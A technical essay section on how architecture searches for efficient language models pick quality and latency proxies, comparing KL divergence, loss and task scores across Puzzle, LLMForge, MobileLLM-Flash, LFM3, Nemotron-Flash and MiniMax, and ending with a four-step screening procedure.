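### Loss, divergence or task accuracy

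NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) compared several measures of quality within one search. The search replaces parts of a trained model to make it faster. For Llama-3.1-70B, each of the 80 layers has 54 possible replacements, formed from six attention options and nine feed-forward options. That gives about 10^138 designs, far too many to test.

One architecture search scored replacement parts one at a time instead of testing whole designs. Each replacement was first trained to imitate the part it would replace, then put into the original model with everything else unchanged, and scored by how much worse the model became. A design's predicted quality was the sum of these scores. The search also timed each replacement on the target hardware. A solver then found, within seconds, the combination with the best total score that met limits on memory, throughput and latency.

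They tried three scores. One was ordinary loss and another was accuracy on a task. The third was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the original gives to a token and q is the probability the altered model gives. The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the program averages it over a text. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, both models have a loss of 0.69, but the divergence between them is 0.42.

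In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing parts by divergence gave better designs than choosing them by loss, as judged by a combination of MMLU and MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten. Divergence was therefore a better proxy than loss, and it could be measured without running any tasks. But it requires an original model to imitate, which a search that trains every candidate from scratch doesn't have.

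Task accuracy gave a mixed result. Bercovich and colleagues split MMLU's 57 subjects into two halves, chose parts by accuracy on one half, and tested the finished model on the other:

| Parts chosen by | Unseen half of MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first half | 66.24 | 7.57 |
| Divergence | 64.94 | 8.06 |

Choosing by task accuracy improved results on subjects that the search had not used, but the resulting model was worse at conversation. The model chosen by divergence scores 1.8 points higher on the average of the MMLU score and ten times the MT-Bench score, a measure that Bercovich and colleagues use elsewhere. Searching on task scores improves the abilities that the tasks cover, possibly at the expense of other abilities.

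Adding up separate scores also assumes that the parts don't interact. Suppose either of two attention layers can look up a name from earlier in the text. Removing just one does little harm, so both appear unimportant, but removing both destroys the ability. *DASH* (2026) argues for searching hybrids directly instead of assembling them from isolated layer scores. The versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it found this way scored higher on RULER, the long-context test, than the scores published for a layer-selection method.

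### Different hardware, different designs

Bercovich and colleagues note that the solver's choices depend on the hardware and how people use it. With one request at a time and little memory, the solver trimmed feed-forward layers and gave low priority to shrinking the KV cache, which has little effect there. This agrees with the byte counts for phones.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *LLMForge*, tested this more directly by running the same search for four types of hardware. For an A100 GPU, the search chose layers of nearly uniform width with the widest attention heads. For Eyeriss and Gemmini, two accelerator designs where reading the cache takes up most of the decode cost, it cut the number of KV heads sharply and widened the feed-forward layers to compensate. For the fourth, FLAT, it chose the smallest model, with few layers and narrow heads.

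Cache size might therefore be a reasonable proxy on Eyeriss or Gemmini, even though it is a poor one on a phone with short prompts. However, Jiang and colleagues measured only the A100 and simulated the other three chips. Their account of how the best design changes between chips therefore depends on the simulator being right about where each chip spends its time.

Their quality measure was further removed from task scores than Meta's. They trained a small network on more than 2,000 designs to predict validation loss from the layout alone, and the search used these predictions. On 411 unseen designs, the predicted and true losses had a tau of 0.58, so they ranked 79 per cent of pairs in the same order. An engineer using the predictions for a first screening would have had to keep the top 262 designs on average, nearly two-thirds of the total, to be sure of keeping all of the best 5 per cent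 (about 20 designs).

### Why two searches disagreed about sliding windows

Measuring on a device doesn't guarantee that two teams will reach the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that skipping attention in a layer consistently gave a better trade-off than sliding-window attention. Liquid AI found sliding windows to be the best addition to LFM3. The two searches differed in several ways:

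| | MobileLLM-Flash | LFM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices timed | One phone's CPU | 14 combinations of device and software |
| Text length | 2,000 tokens | Long contexts, for agents |
| Window | 256 tokens in training, at least 1,024 on the phone | 256 tokens |
| What the window competed with | No attention in that layer | A short convolution |

The window size alone could explain much of the disagreement. With 2,048 tokens, full attention compares about 2.1 million token pairs. A 256-token window reduces this by 77 per cent, but a 1,024-token window reduces it by only 25 per cent. ExecuTorch required the larger window, and extra computation cancelled even that saving. With 8,192 tokens, a 256-token window reduces the number of pairs by 94 per cent.

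Meta's search may also have combined the disadvantages of both window sizes. Its training used the 256-token window, which limits how much context a layer can attend to, but its phone timings had to use a window of at least 1,024 tokens, which reduces the speedup. If each candidate's loss and latency came from these different settings, the search was unlikely to select sliding windows.

Text length and devices probably matter too. Liquid AI's LFM2 search, run on one phone and one laptop, also left out sliding windows. Meta's result is a good reason to avoid them for short prompts in the version of ExecuTorch that Meta tested, but neither company's result shows that sliding windows are a poor choice in general.

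Huang and colleagues raise a related objection to LFM2. Liquid AI concluded that recurrent layers weren't worth their running time on phones and laptops, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the layers may have been rejected only because no one had written well-optimised kernels for them. The objection is plausible, since Chen and colleagues nearly eliminated a hybrid's speed disadvantage with software changes alone.

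Meta's search has the same limitation in a stronger form. Huang and colleagues allowed only operations that ExecuTorch already supported, which excluded recurrent layers. This is reasonable for a model that will ship next month, because users will have the existing software. If a company expects to keep a design for years, an engineer could compare each layer's measured time with its roofline estimate. A large gap suggests that a better kernel might speed up the layer and that it is too early to reject it.

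### A score that rewarded fast, useless models

A search that measures accuracy and latency also needs a sensible way to combine them. *Device-First Feedback* (Din, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose image classifiers and scored them on a Samsung tablet. Each round produced 20 networks. The program trained each one briefly on a workstation, converted it to 8-bit integers and timed it on the tablet. Each network's score was its accuracy after conversion divided by its latency. The program added a round's networks to the language model's training examples only if the round's best score was at least 99 per cent of the previous best.

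Testing on the tablet revealed a problem that workstation accuracy would have hidden. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class image test, the best workstation accuracy rose from 57.7 per cent in the first round to 67.6 per cent in the second, while the best tablet score fell by 59 per cent. In the fifth and sixth rounds, average accuracy after conversion was only 18 per cent, though the best networks reached 57 to 64 per cent on the workstation. These figures compare the best networks with the average, so they don't measure how much accuracy an individual network lost in conversion.

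On the harder CIFAR-100, the tablet score, which divides accuracy by latency, was itself misleading. Average accuracy after conversion was 1.3 to 1.6 per cent in the later rounds, close to the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 classes. Dividing such low accuracies by latency mostly ranks networks by speed. A network with 1 per cent accuracy that takes 1 millisecond scores the same as one with 50 per cent accuracy that takes 50 milliseconds. Din and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio favours fast, inaccurate models and suggest separate minimum standards for accuracy and latency. Liquid AI's LFM2 search avoided part of this problem by setting separate device budgets and keeping quality as its own goal.

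The measurements were also coarse. Din and colleagues tested each converted network on 256 images, so one extra correct answer raised its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. That is enough to change a ranking when accuracies are near 1 per cent.

### The price and limits of task scores

Measuring latency directly doesn't take much time. If each of Meta's 800 phone timings took five minutes, one phone could finish them in less than three days. Training took far more compute. The 200 trials used 520 billion tokens, compared with 3.9 trillion for the final training of the three chosen models.

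Once a candidate has been trained, testing it on tasks adds little computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so a set of tests that required the model to read 20 million tokens would add about 0.3 per cent to the computation for one of Meta's trials. Tests that require long written answers take more, but saving computation is still a weak reason to prefer loss to task scores.

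Noise is a better reason. Suppose two equally good designs take a test of 1,000 questions, and exactly one design is right on each of 200 questions. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √200/1,000, or 1.4 percentage points, by chance. Reducing this to half a point takes 8,000 questions. Liquid AI used more than 50 evaluations, which reduces this noise, but more questions can't remove the variation between training runs. For small, briefly trained models, the answer probabilities that worked well in *DataDecide* are a useful compromise.

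A set of tasks is also a proxy for what users will do, and a search can exploit its gaps as Goodhart's law describes. Fu and colleagues provide a clear example from the later development of Nemotron-Flash-3B. They continued training the model in three versions, replacing some of its full-attention layers with sliding windows of 8,000 tokens:

| Attention layers | Tokens/s, many requests | Average of 16 tasks | Recall tasks |
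|---|---|---|---|
| 3 full | 2,939 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| 2 full, 1 window | 3,737 | 60.7 | 73.4 |
| 1 full, 2 windows | 4,657 | 60.8 | 73.8 |

Fu and colleagues recommend keeping at least two full-attention layers. The third version, which has only one, is 58 per cent faster than the first and slightly better at recall, but it did much worse at longer lengths when they hid a fact in a long text and asked for it. The standard recall tasks probably didn't show this because their documents fit inside the window.

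The Chinese company MiniMax had a similar problem with much larger models. Its M1 model mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, which needs less compute. Its successor, M2, returned to full attention in every layer. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, M2 has 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token.

MiniMax (2025) explained that small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At larger scale, they were worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting several facts spread through a text. VentureBeat reports that this weakness led the company to choose full attention despite the extra computation it needs. MiniMax had used task scores, as Liquid AI recommends, but missed the weakness because the tasks were too easy and the models too small. It then built new measures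 for multi-hop reasoning, but could not be sure that these would still predict real performance at a larger scale.

MiniMax's return to full attention in M2 was a judgement about particular methods in 2025, not a conclusion that efficient attention can't work. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a researcher working on hybrids, objected to readers who thought the company's post ruled out efficient attention. In May 2026, MiniMax previewed a form of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only selected parts of the earlier text. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's figures of 9.7 times faster prefill and 15.6 times faster decode with a million tokens in context.

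### A procedure that uses both

These searches support using proxies to discard poor designs and direct measurements to choose among good ones. None of the teams has published results for the whole procedure, but each step has some evidence behind it:

1. **Time designs before training them.** An engineer can measure latency and peak memory first, on the software and prompt lengths that users will have. Designs that exceed the limits drop out. Where a layer is far slower than its roofline estimate, the engineer checks the kernel before rejecting it.
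2. **Screen the rest with short training runs.** Loss, or divergence from an existing model, can remove the clearly worse designs. The cut should be generous, given how many designs Jiang and colleagues would have had to keep. A test of recall from long text belongs in this step, since loss and short tasks can both miss that weakness.
3. **Check the proxy among the finalists.** The engineer trains about 20 of them for longer, scores them on tasks, and calculates tau between the proxy and the task scores. A smaller group gives a poor estimate. With 8 designs, a useless proxy produces a tau above 0.29 about one time in six. With 20 designs, the corresponding figure is 0.16. If tau is low, task scores should decide.
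4. **Confirm the winner on new tests.** These should include tasks and at least one device that played no part in the search. For a model meant to handle 32,000 tokens, that means hiding facts throughout a text of 32,000 tokens and timing the model with the context full.
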